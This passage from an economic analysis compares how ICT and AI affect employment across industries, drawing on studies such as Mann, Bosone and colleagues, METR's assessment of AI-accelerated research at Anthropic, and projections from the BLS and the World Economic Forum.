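Heavy IT use was associated with larger job losses in manufacturing but larger job gains in services. Combining the two sectors hides this difference. Across both, employment fell by 14.8 per cent among IT producers, 4.5 per cent among heavy users and 0.2 per cent among other users. The producers did worst, whereas in India they had done best.

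The size of the gain in services depends on the final year. By 2008, employment in IT-intensive services had risen by about 12 per cent since 2001, compared with 5 per cent for the whole economy. It then fell by 5.9 per cent in one year because of the recession. Mann finds that IT-intensive businesses generally expanded more in good years and cut more in bad ones, which makes any elasticity for them sensitive to the business cycle.

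Which industries count as heavy ICT users also depends on the measure of intensity. Mann measured intensity as the share of an industry's purchases from other industries that went to hardware, software and IT services. On that measure, wholesale trade, retail trade, banking and insurance were below average, although they are the classic ICT users in the European studies. Car makers and education, which van Ark and colleagues had put in the non-ICT group, were above average. The growth of 5.1 per cent therefore applies more to lawyers, schools and head offices than to shops and banks.

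The French and American results show the same contrast between manufacturing and services, even though they are based on different definitions. Van Ark and colleagues had similarly found that productivity growth and employment growth moved in opposite directions mainly in manufacturing. One likely reason is that foreign competition is stronger in manufacturing.

### When a second technology arrives

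The effect of a new technology may also depend on the equipment an industry already has. Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Robots, ICT and employment*, a Bank for International Settlements paper covering 20 European countries between 1995 and 2020. They compared 301 combinations of country and sector, mostly in manufacturing, by the increase in robots per employee and the average yearly investment in ICT as a percentage of fixed assets.

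The table gives the change in annual employment growth, in percentage points, that went with about 7 extra robots per 100 employees. Low and high ICT investment mean the 10th and 90th percentiles of the sample:

| Robots in 1995 | Low ICT investment | High ICT investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | just under +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Some | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Robots were associated with more jobs in three of the four cases and with fewer in the last. Bosone and colleagues suggest that an industry needs extra staff and retraining for its first robots, but can more easily replace people with additional robots once it is familiar with them.

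The negative result is the least certain of the four. It comes from at most 75 observations, because fewer than a quarter of the combinations had any robots in 1995. It is also statistically significant only when ICT investment exceeds 1.4 per cent of fixed assets, a level that just 5 per cent of the sample reached. All four results are correlations, and an industry may both hire people and buy robots because its sales are growing.

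ICT investment by itself was associated with faster employment growth, by about a quarter of a percentage point a year for a typical difference in investment between sectors. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that heavy ICT users lose jobs. But the study does not measure output, so employment elasticity in sectors that used ICT heavily could still have fallen.

### The results side by side

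In the table below, a plus sign means that employment rose as output grew, rose over the period, or was higher where industries used more of the technology. A minus sign means the opposite. Outside India, the signs follow the division between manufacturing and services more closely than that between producers and users.

| Country | Period | Group | Measure | Sign | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
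| India | 2000–10 | ICT-producing services | Employment elasticity | + (0.88 to 1.17) | Kumar |
| India | 2000–10 | ICT users | Employment elasticity | + (0.22 to 0.28) | Kumar |
| US | 1996–2000 | Wholesale, retail and finance | Elasticity of hours | + (0.17) | Denis and colleagues |
| EU | 1996–2000 | Wholesale, retail and finance | Elasticity of hours | + (0.34) | Denis and colleagues |
| US | 1995–2000 | Computer makers | Employment elasticity | − (about −0.1) | van Ark and colleagues |
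| OECD countries | 1999–2016 | ICT industry | Regression slope | + (0.21) | Görkey |
| US | 2001–09 | IT hardware producers | Change in employment | − (39.7%) | Mann |
| US | 2001–09 | Software and IT-services producers | Change in employment | + (3.2%) | Mann |
| US | 2001–09 | IT-intensive manufacturing | Change in employment | − (34.3%) | Mann |
| US | 2001–09 | IT-intensive services | Change in employment | + (5.1%) | Mann |
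| France | 1994–2007 | ICT-using manufacturing | Link between ICT intensity and employment | − | Chevalier and Luciani |
| France | 1994–2007 | Services | Link between ICT intensity and employment | + | Chevalier and Luciani |
| 20 European countries | 1995–2020 | Sectors without robots in 1995 | Link between robots and employment growth | + | Bosone and colleagues |
| 20 European countries | 1995–2020 | Sectors with robots in 1995, low ICT investment | Link between robots and employment growth | + | Bosone and colleagues |
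| 20 European countries | 1995–2020 | Sectors with robots in 1995, high ICT investment | Link between robots and employment growth | − | Bosone and colleagues |

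## Where AI differs from ICT as a general-purpose technology

The ICT-era pattern was irregular. Even a regular one would help forecast AI's effects only if AI resembled ICT in the ways that determined who lost jobs, and it does in several of them.

### What AI and ICT have in common

ICT reached almost every industry, and AI is spreading widely too. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In some countries over half the population uses AI, although the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the United States, finance is among the heaviest users of AI, as it was of ICT.

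AI and ICT both keep improving, and both require firms to invest in more than the technology itself. *Information technology and the U.S. productivity acceleration* (Fernald and Ramnath, 2003) explains that firms had to retrain staff and reorganise production to benefit from computers. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) finds that an AI model can do complex work for a firm only if it has the right background information, and that supplying this may require some firms to make expensive changes to their data and organisation.

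AI is software that runs on chips in data centres, so one could reasonably treat it as the latest stage of ICT and expect employment elasticity to fall gradually among its heaviest users.

These common features don't determine which industries lose jobs, however. Electricity has them too, and some of its largest effects were on factory work and housework. Five more specific features could change how AI affects producers and adopters:

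| Feature | ICT | AI | Effect on the producer–adopter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Routine clerical and production work | Routine office work, plus programming and other professional work | Could reverse it |
| Purchase | Mostly bought as equipment and software | Often rented | Makes it harder to measure |
| Speed | Years or decades to reach most users | Faster than the internet or the personal computer | Changes its timing |
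| Delay before productivity gains | Five years or more in many firms | Not yet known | Changes its timing |
| Self-improvement | People did most of the research | AI speeds up AI research | Conjecture |

### From routine tasks to professional ones

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) explained in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers of that era needed explicit instructions, so they could replace people only in tasks that follow fixed rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. They could not replace someone who had to diagnose an unusual fault or persuade a client, but they gave that person information faster. Computers therefore reduced demand for clerks and production workers and increased it for many professionals. This fits the growth of professional services in Europe and the United States in the late 1990s.

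Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of a task first. Appel and colleagues classified a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude from August 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 per cent, education 12 per cent, science 7 per cent, and business and finance only 3 per cent. Companies that connect Claude to their own software use it even more for programming, and also for office administration. They handed over a task for completion in 77 per cent of uses, compared with about half of conversations on Claude's website.

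These figures describe one developer's customers, who may include an unusually large number of programmers. The small share for finance may also mean that banks use other models. Handing a task to AI doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, since most jobs consist of many tasks. Still, the figures leave little doubt that AI does work that only professionals used to do, and some of the clerical work that had not yet been computerized.

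A made-up example shows how this could change the ranking of industries. A payroll bureau employs 80 clerks and 20 professionals, and a law firm employs 20 clerks and 80 professionals. If computers halve the time that clerical work takes, the payroll bureau needs 40 per cent fewer people for the same output, and the law firm needs 10 per cent fewer. If AI then cuts the time for all work by a quarter, both need 25 per cent fewer people than they did after computers, so the payroll bureau no longer has the larger percentage saving.

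Among adopters, the pressure on jobs therefore shifts towards law, consulting, accounting and similar services. Whether these services lose jobs still depends on how much more their customers buy. The example also assumes that AI saves time evenly across tasks, but a lawyer who drafts contracts faster may spend the saved time on negotiations that AI can't conduct. AI would then help lawyers much as computers did.

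The change matters more for producers. Computers could not do the programming that Indian software firms sold, but AI can do a growing part of it. Only this difference could fully reverse the split, and the recent stall in hiring at American software publishers is consistent with such a reversal. Chip makers and data-centre builders are less affected because much of their work is physical.

### From buying equipment to renting a service

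In the ICT era, firms mostly bought their computers and software, and statisticians recorded the spending as investment. Many firms now pay for AI by subscription or by usage, while a cloud company or model developer owns the chips. Statisticians generally count these payments as purchases of services rather than investment. A ratio based on investment therefore includes the data centre's chips but misses their use by firms that adopt AI.

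Suppose two insurers each spend $2 million a year on AI, $1 million on other ICT equipment and $20 million on buildings and other assets. One buys its own AI servers and software, and the other rents the same service. Kumar's measure of ICT intensity, ICT investment as a percentage of non-ICT investment, gives:

- **Insurer that buys:** (2 + 1) / 20 = 15 per cent
- **Insurer that rents:** 1 / 20 = 5 per cent

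The second insurer would look like a light user although it uses exactly as much AI.

Renting also distorts the employment elasticity, because a rental payment reduces value added and the purchase of a server does not. Suppose each insurer had value added of $60 million last year, before it used AI. This year the two make the same sales and hire the same number of people, which raises employment at each by 1 per cent. Before any rental payment, sales growth raises value added to $63 million. For the insurer that buys, output grows by 5 per cent and the elasticity is 0.2. For the one that rents, the $2 million payment reduces value added to $61 million, so output grows by only 1.7 per cent and the elasticity is 0.6.

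An economist who repeated the Indian analysis for AI could therefore put heavy adopters in the low-intensity group and also find that their elasticity had hardly fallen. AI would then seem not to follow the ICT pattern even if it did. Elasticity is distorted only while a firm's spending on rented AI grows faster than its output, but this is now true of many adopters.

Mann's measure of IT intensity would capture more AI spending because it counts IT services bought from other industries as well as hardware and software, but it would not separate AI from ordinary IT support. Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI avoid the accounting problem, but a yes or no answer does not show how much they use it.

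Renting AI also lets a small firm start using it without raising money for equipment, and cancel if the results disappoint. Adoption may therefore spread sooner and reverse more easily than investment in computers did. Neither effect is a reason to expect job losses among producers rather than adopters.

### Faster adoption and much faster price falls

Americans adopted AI faster than the internet or the personal computer. Appel and colleagues, drawing on research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, report that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. Personal computers spread even more slowly, taking 20 years from the first mass-market model in 1981 to reach most American homes. By 2025, 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023.

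These comparisons somewhat favour AI. A household had to buy a computer and, later, an internet connection, whereas most people already had both when AI arrived. The figures also count anyone who uses AI, including an employee who uses it to rewrite an occasional email. They therefore show how quickly people tried the technology rather than how quickly firms reorganised around it.

AI's price has fallen faster than those of earlier technologies. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They put this at six times the rate at which computing power became cheaper, which implies that the price of computing fell by about a third a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent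 on a test of doctoral-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold two years later. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price fall. Another reader noted that a finished piece of work also requires retries and someone to check it, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Both objections are reasonable, but either adjustment would have to be very large to bring a 13-fold annual fall close to the slow price declines of other technologies.

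Cheap AI removes one obstacle to passing savings on to customers, the cost of the technology. That cost probably explains why ICT reduced labour demand in finance. If the AI bill for the same work falls from $1 million to about $77,000 in a year, most of the labour saving can reach customers. Where demand is elastic, sales are then more likely to grow enough to save jobs. But cheaper AI also gives firms a reason to automate tasks that were previously too cheap to be worth automating.

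Lower prices alone may not speed up adoption much. Appel and colleagues found that businesses used Claude most for tasks that tended to cost more, and concluded that a model's capabilities influence its use more than its price does. Many firms will also move to newer, more expensive models instead of spending less.

Adjusting prices for quality lowered computer makers' measured employment elasticity, and falling AI prices could do the same for model developers. Suppose a model developer doubles its staff in a year while its revenue grows fourfold. If prices don't change, employment grows by 100 per cent and output by 300 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.33. If statisticians instead recorded a 13-fold price fall, real output would be 52 times as large and the elasticity would drop to 0.02. An actual price index would probably fall by less, since customers keep switching to better models. Even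 so, model developers could have a very low elasticity while hiring rapidly.

Speed affects how people lose jobs, though it does not on its own determine who loses them. An industry that comes to need 20 per cent fewer workers over ten years has to shrink by about 2 per cent a year, which it can often manage by not replacing people who retire. If the same change takes three years, the industry has to shrink by about 7 per cent a year and will probably have to lay people off.

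### Why productivity gains came late to users

In the ICT era, firms that bought computers often waited years for the benefits. Fernald and Ramnath compare this delay with the adoption of electricity. At first, factories replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same central shaft, and gained little. The main gains came later, when engineers put small motors throughout the factory and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work.

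Brynjolfsson and Hitt, whose work Fernald and Ramnath summarise, followed 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994 and found that the full benefits of computers took at least five to seven years to appear. Basu, Fernald, Oulton and Srinivasan (2003) found a similar delay across industries. Industries that had invested more in ICT during the 1980s and early 1990s tended to see total factor productivity accelerate more in the late 1990s. Studies that compared ICT investment and productivity growth in the same years rarely found much of a link.

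The delay is a plausible but unproven explanation for that weak link. Better management unrelated to computers could have raised productivity in the late 1990s. Economists also disagreed about how much of the acceleration in total factor productivity took place outside ICT production. Basu and colleagues put it at 0.88 of 1.17 percentage points, while Oliner and Sichel put it at 0.06 of 0.41 points.

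Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. While a firm reorganises, it pays people to develop new procedures and train their colleagues. This is an investment, but the accounts mostly leave it out of output, so measured productivity dips. Later the firm benefits from the new procedures and measured productivity rises steeply. Here is how that might look in a firm that hires ten extra people to reorganise its work around AI:

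| | Workers | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| During reorganisation | 110 | 105 | 0.95 |
| After reorganisation | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |

In the first stage, employment grows by 10 per cent and output by 5 per cent, so the employment elasticity is 2. In the second, employment falls by 9 per cent while output grows by 24 per cent, so it is about −0.4. Over the whole period, the elasticity is zero. An economist who looked only at the first stage would conclude that AI had made the firm hire more people for each unit of output.

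Firms may also reorganise with the staff they have, without a burst of hiring. And the pattern for a whole industry can differ from the pattern for one firm, especially if existing firms shrink before new ones grow. But if a delay of five to seven years applied to AI, firms that began to use it seriously in 2023 would not see its full benefits until 2028 to 2030. Steady employment at those firms in 2026 would then be weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

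It is reasonable to expect a shorter delay with AI, because employees can use it by typing or speaking, without specialised training, and firms already have the computers and networks it needs. AI may also help firms work out how to use it. Appel and colleagues credit this idea to the economist Anton Korinek, who suggests that AI could take the role skilled workers played when earlier technologies spread.

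However, much of the ICT-era delay came from learning and regulation rather than from installing equipment. Managers had to learn which changes worked, often by watching other firms' mistakes. Gust and Marquez found that industrial countries with more burdensome rules, especially on employment, adopted ICT more slowly and had slower productivity growth. Better AI models don't remove such rules, and Appel and colleagues' finding that firms may need to modernise their data and organisation first also suggests that part of the old delay remains.

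A shorter delay would bring forward job losses and gains among adopters. It could also reduce the apparent lead of software producers, which may exist partly because they had less reorganising to do. If so, banks and law firms could follow in a few years, and what looks like a reversal of the ICT pattern would be a difference in timing.

### When AI speeds up its own development

ICT producers also improved their products quickly. Fernald and Ramnath note that chips improved faster after 1995, largely because Intel and AMD were competing to release new ones. Engineers used computers to design those chips, but people still did most of the research. AI developers can now use AI to do parts of their research.

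The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

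METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

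A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in what each researcher can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through a simple model. Progress depends on training power as well as on better methods, so if training power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each:

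research progress = √labour × √computing power for experiments

Labour must increase four- to ninefold to make methods improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Further improvements also become harder to find, so Cotra suggests the required increase may now be about tenfold. Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. In Tadepalli's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. METR's statement does not answer this objection because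 it concerns the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments.

If each researcher can do ten times as much, a developer could do the same amount of research with a tenth of the staff. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has cut its staff this way, and Cotra assumes that its human workforce is still growing at about its earlier rate. Developers are racing one another, so they have used the extra capacity to do more research. In the demand view's terms, their demand for research is elastic. People who do the parts of research that AI can't do may become more valuable, because their decisions now direct much more work.

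Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier. Revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million in the twelve months to September, up from $1.4 million in an earlier twelve-month period. The increase may owe more to serving extra customers with extra computers than to automated research. These figures support the expectation that a model developer can add jobs quickly and still have a low employment elasticity.

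The claim that self-improvement will cut jobs among AI producers is conjecture. It would be more plausible if AI could carry out the most important parts of model training alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although it is unclear how far the findings apply to complex work outside research. Even if AI could do that training work alone, the direct job losses would be small because model developers employ so few people.

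Self-improvement could affect far more jobs through the models that developers sell. If progress stays twice as fast, abilities that would have taken four years to develop would take two. Software firms and other adopters would then have less time to find new customers or retrain staff before AI could do more of their work. But if reorganisation still takes five years, many adopters will fall further behind what AI can do, and the effect on their jobs will come later than the models' abilities alone would suggest.

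## What forecasts say about AI job losses by industry

Economists forecast AI's effect on jobs in three main ways. They score how much of each occupation's work AI could do and add up the scores by industry, they ask employers about their hiring plans, or they project each industry's output and productivity and estimate how many workers it will need. These methods can give opposite answers for the same industry, mostly because they rely on different assumptions about AI adoption, labour savings and demand.

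### How an exposure score becomes a number of jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026, combine five sets of scores for occupations. Two measure whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A third measures how closely ten uses of AI match the abilities a job requires. The last two are based on what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The agency ranks occupations on each set and sorts them into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

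These ranks cannot be converted into numbers of jobs, because they show which occupations are more exposed than others but not how much of their work AI could do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its groups do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. The three theoretical sets also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

A forecaster who wants a number of jobs needs a score that measures a share of the work, and then has to add assumptions. Suppose an insurance industry has 100,000 workers and an exposure of 35 per cent:

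| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could speed up 35% of the work | Work equal to 35,000 jobs is exposed |
| Labour saving | AI halves the time this work takes | Up to 17,500 jobs' worth of time saved |
| Adoption | Firms use AI for half of this work by the forecast date | 8,750 fewer workers for the same output |
| Weak demand | Price elasticity of demand is 0.5 | 4,500 fewer workers |
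| Strong demand | Price elasticity of demand is 1.5 | 4,700 more workers |

The last two rows assume that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. From the same score, one forecaster could truthfully report 35,000 "affected" jobs and another a gain of 4,700. Many exposure-based forecasts leave out the demand step, which amounts to assuming that lower prices bring in no extra customers.

The best-known estimate from a bank is *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) by Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work tasks, including 46 per cent in office and administrative support and 44 per cent in legal work, but only 6 per cent in construction. To estimate the effect on jobs, they assumed that AI would replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the tasks,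 and help those in occupations where it could do between a tenth and a half. On that basis, AI would replace 7 per cent of American workers and help 63 per cent.

The cutoff of one half matters as much as the scores, because an occupation with 51 per cent of its tasks exposed counts as replaced and one with 49 per cent counts as helped. In August 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of workers if widely adopted, but between 3 and 14 per cent under other assumptions.

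The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that theoretical measures often overestimate job losses because they are based on what is technically possible and leave out whether it is worth the cost or politically acceptable. But exposure scores based on the AI of 2023 will be too low for occupations where AI has since become much better, most obviously programming.

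### What employers expect

Employers know their budgets and order books, which task scores leave out. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 large employers in 22 industries and 55 economies. Extrapolating from their answers, the Forum expects employers to create 170 million jobs and eliminate 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These totals also include the effects of ageing populations, the move to clean energy and slower economic growth. The Forum expects AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million. About 40 per cent of the employers expected to cut staff where AI could automate tasks.

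The results by occupation suggest which industries would gain jobs. Bank tellers, postal clerks and data-entry clerks are among the fastest-declining occupations, and software developers are among the fastest-growing. Construction workers and nurses are among the occupations expected to add many jobs. So the employers expected banks to need fewer clerks, as the ICT pattern would suggest, but they did not expect AI to reduce demand for programmers.

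The survey of large firms cannot capture the plans of companies that don't exist yet, and it may overstate growth if several competitors each expect to win the same customers. The Forum published the results in January 2025, so the employers answered before AI could do much of the programming it does now.

### The official American projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the most detailed figures by industry. It starts with the labour force and the whole economy, then projects output and employment in each industry, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The latest edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), came out on 27 August and covers 2025 to 2035. The agency expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent, or 5.9 million jobs, compared with 10.9 per cent in the previous decade.

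AI has only a limited role in these figures. The agency assumes that productivity will grow in line with historical experience and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so its method cannot project mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would be higher and projected employment would not change. The results would change if productivity grew faster in some industries than in others, but the agency has no data for estimating such differences and considers any guess too speculative. It adjusts its projections only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. According to slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its staff use exposure scores to choose which occupations to study before deciding whether to adjust.

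Sector figures for employment and output from the Bureau of Labor Statistics make it possible to calculate the employment elasticity that the projections imply. (Output here means total sales, not value added.)

| Sector | Elasticity, 2015–25 | Projected elasticity, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.47 | 0.33 |
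| Retail trade | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Construction | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| Private health care and social assistance | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| All industries | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The fall in finance's elasticity is more likely to come from the way the agency ties total employment to the labour force than from heavy adoption of AI. The agency expects output to grow almost as fast as before (2.0 per cent a year, against 2.2) with far fewer additional workers, so the elasticity has to fall in most industries whatever the effect of AI. It also falls steeply in construction and health care, where AI can do much less of the work.

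Past projections have predicted the direction of employment changes better than their size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation* compares the projections for 2014–24 with what happened. The agency expected manufacturing's share of employment to fall from 8.7 to 7.6 per cent, and it fell to 8.1. It expected construction's share to rise from 4.4 to 4.6 per cent, and it rose to 5.2. In retail the projected share was 10.8 per cent and the actual share was 9.8, a gap of roughly 1.6 million jobs. The agency now expects retailers to lose 27,500 jobs by 2035, a change far smaller than that error.

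The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also revised its employment growth forecasts for the industries that produce AI. Since the previous edition, it has lowered its forecast from 19.3 to 14.2 per cent for software publishers and from 15.8 to 13.1 per cent for computer systems design. It has raised its forecast for cloud and data-processing firms from 20.3 to 25.1 per cent because it expects faster AI adoption to increase demand for computing.

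### A forecast built on ICT-era relationships

An older forecast allows a partial check on this kind of work. *The Sectoral Impact of the Digitisation of the Economy* (Saam, Niebel and Schulte, 2017), a study for the European Commission, estimated how ICT would change employment between 2000 and 2021 in 14 industries across nine EU countries, the United States, Japan and China. It used data for 1995–2007 to estimate how industries responded to ICT, then applied the results to actual figures up to 2014 for most countries and to forecasts after that.

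Their method follows the one that Spiezia and colleagues used for the OECD. In the notation used earlier, a 1 per cent fall in the cost of using ICT changes an industry's employment by this percentage:

s × [η(1 − m) + θm − σ]

Here s is ICT's share of the industry's costs, and σ measures how readily firms replace labour with ICT. η is the price elasticity of demand, and θ is the percentage rise in demand when incomes rise by 1 per cent. m is the share of value added that firms keep as extra profit, which becomes someone's income. Customers receive the rest of the saving as lower prices. Employment falls if σ is larger than the sum of the two demand terms.

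Suppose ICT makes up 5 per cent of costs, η is 0.5, m is 0.1, θ is 1 and σ is 1.2. The bracket is then −0.65, so a 10 per cent fall in the cost of ICT reduces employment by about 0.3 per cent. The effects in the study are typically this small because ICT accounts for only about 5 per cent of costs in the average industry.

ICT's share was much higher in finance, at 10 to 15 per cent, and finance customers responded weakly to lower prices. Saam and colleagues therefore expected further ICT investment to eliminate the most jobs in finance and in information and communication, and very few in construction and agriculture. Across all the countries, they predicted a loss of 15 million jobs outside the ICT sectors by 2021. They also predicted a gain of around 30 million jobs among makers of electrical and optical equipment, which include computer and chip makers, and several million more in ICT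 services.

The prediction for equipment makers was badly wrong in most places. Saam and colleagues point out that employment in that industry had fallen in every country they studied except China, and they advise caution about the result. Part of the problem is that their formula for the effect of producers' productivity growth includes the extra sales that come from lower prices but leaves out the labour saved on each unit. Price elasticities in most industries were between 0.4 and 0.7, with equipment makers towards the top of that range. Once the labour saving is included, a price elasticity of 0.7 means that a 1 per cent rise in productivity reduces employment by about 0.3 per cent, so the prediction would probably have had the right sign.

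The same mistake is easy to make with AI producers, by assuming that booming demand for chips or software must mean booming employment.

The forecast for adopters is harder to check, because it compares employment with what it would have been without new ICT. American employment in finance and insurance grew by 11.7 per cent between 2015 and 2025. That doesn't contradict the study, because it put the loss from ICT at less than half a per cent a year in every industry, and other growth could easily have outweighed that. Retail employment fell by 0.8 per cent while output rose by 41 per cent. This fits the prediction that trade would lose jobs, though online shopping changed more about retail than the cost of shops' equipment.

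### Comparing the old groups with the new forecasts

The table lists the ICT-era groups alongside the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projections for individual industries. The exposure column is only a rough rating of how much of each industry's work consists of reading, writing, calculating or programming, because the agency scores occupations rather than industries.

| Industry | ICT-era group | AI exposure | Projected employment change, 2025–35 (%) | Implied elasticity |
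|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, data processing and web hosting | Producer | High | +25.1 | 0.54 |
| Software publishers | Producer | High | +14.2 | 0.34 |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | Producer | Moderate | +8.2 | 0.32 |
| Telecommunications | Producer | Moderate | −9.9 | −0.37 |
| Legal services | User | High | +1.4 | 0.21 |
| Finance and insurance | User | High | +2.3 | 0.13 |
| Retail trade | User | Moderate | −0.2 | −0.01 |
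| Private health care and social assistance | Non-ICT | Low to moderate | +9.5 | 0.30 |
| Construction | Non-ICT | Low | +5.0 | 0.42 |

Finance, law and retail fit the old pattern for ICT users. All three have slower projected job growth than the economy as a whole, and finance and retail have a lower elasticity than any producer except telecommunications. Finance and law also have high AI exposure scores. The projections' agreement with the old pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency bases them on historical relationships. If computers slowed hiring in banks and shops, the projections will tend to carry that slowdown forward.

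The projected job gain in finance is also sensitive to productivity growth. The agency expects output per worker in the industry to grow by about 1.5 per cent a year. If it grew one percentage point faster and output still matched the projection, a gain of 154,000 jobs would become a loss of about 500,000. Lower prices could attract enough business to prevent that loss, though the European study's low price elasticity for finance suggests they would not.

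The ICT grouping helps little in forecasting jobs in health care and construction, because classifying them as non-ICT does not indicate how fast demand for either will grow. The agency expects health care and social assistance to provide about 37 per cent of all new jobs, mainly because the population is ageing and chronic disease is becoming more common. Construction has the second-highest elasticity in the table, but its output grows by only 1.2 per cent a year.

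The forecasts disagree most about software. The official projections show growth and the Forum's employers expect it, as the Indian pattern would suggest, but a forecast based on exposure alone would put software among the industries most at risk. In the official projections, output growth at software publishers slows to 4.0 per cent a year while employment growth rises to 1.3 per cent. The elasticity would therefore have to rise from its 2022–25 level of 0.08 to 0.34 just as AI takes over more of the programming. Cloud firms, after a year of job cuts, would need to add about 32 per cent to their October 2026 workforce to reach the level projected for 2035.

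## Whether job losses since 2022 follow industries or occupations

A fourth view is that an industry, such as banking or software publishing, is the wrong unit for predicting job losses. AI does particular tasks, such as answering a customer's question or reconciling two sets of accounts, and people do those tasks in almost every industry. Hospitals employ bookkeepers, builders employ receptionists and banks employ programmers. If AI can do most of a bookkeeper's work, it can do so for all of these employers, whether they once counted as ICT producers, ICT users or neither.

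### Why an industry may be the wrong unit

Suppose banks employ 100,000 people, 30 per cent of them in office jobs that AI could take over, and hospitals employ 300,000, with 10 per cent in such jobs. If AI eliminates a fifth of these jobs in both industries, banks lose 6 per cent of their workforce and hospitals lose 2 per cent. Banks would appear harder hit in a comparison of industries, even though each industry lost 6,000 jobs. If hospitals also hired 10,000 nurses to treat more patients, their total employment would rise by 4,000, and the loss of office jobs would not be visible in the industry totals for hospitals.

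A forecaster could still estimate each industry's losses by adding up the losses expected in its occupations, but the industry label would then contribute nothing to the forecast. Even an occupation may be too broad a category. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives the example of a lawyer or engineer who keeps the same job title while the work shifts from producing drafts to evaluating what AI produces.

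The demand view suggests that AI's effect on an occupation depends on the industry. If cheaper legal advice brings in many new clients, law firms may need more paralegals even after AI takes over half of each paralegal's work. Paralegals in an insurer's legal department wouldn't benefit from this demand, because the insurer doesn't sell legal advice.

If job losses depend on occupation and not industry, jobs within a single industry or firm should disappear mainly in the occupations most exposed to AI, and jobs within a single occupation should disappear at similar rates in every industry.

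### Layoffs, construction jobs and payrolls

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Goldman Sachs's December figures. The bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data-centre building had risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction employment.

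The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. Like New York's mass-layoff notices, it misses jobs that firms decide not to fill. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway or that they made to free up money for AI. The count is also erratic. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI's capabilities did not decline between those months, so the count probably depends on a few large announcements and on how employers choose to explain their cuts.

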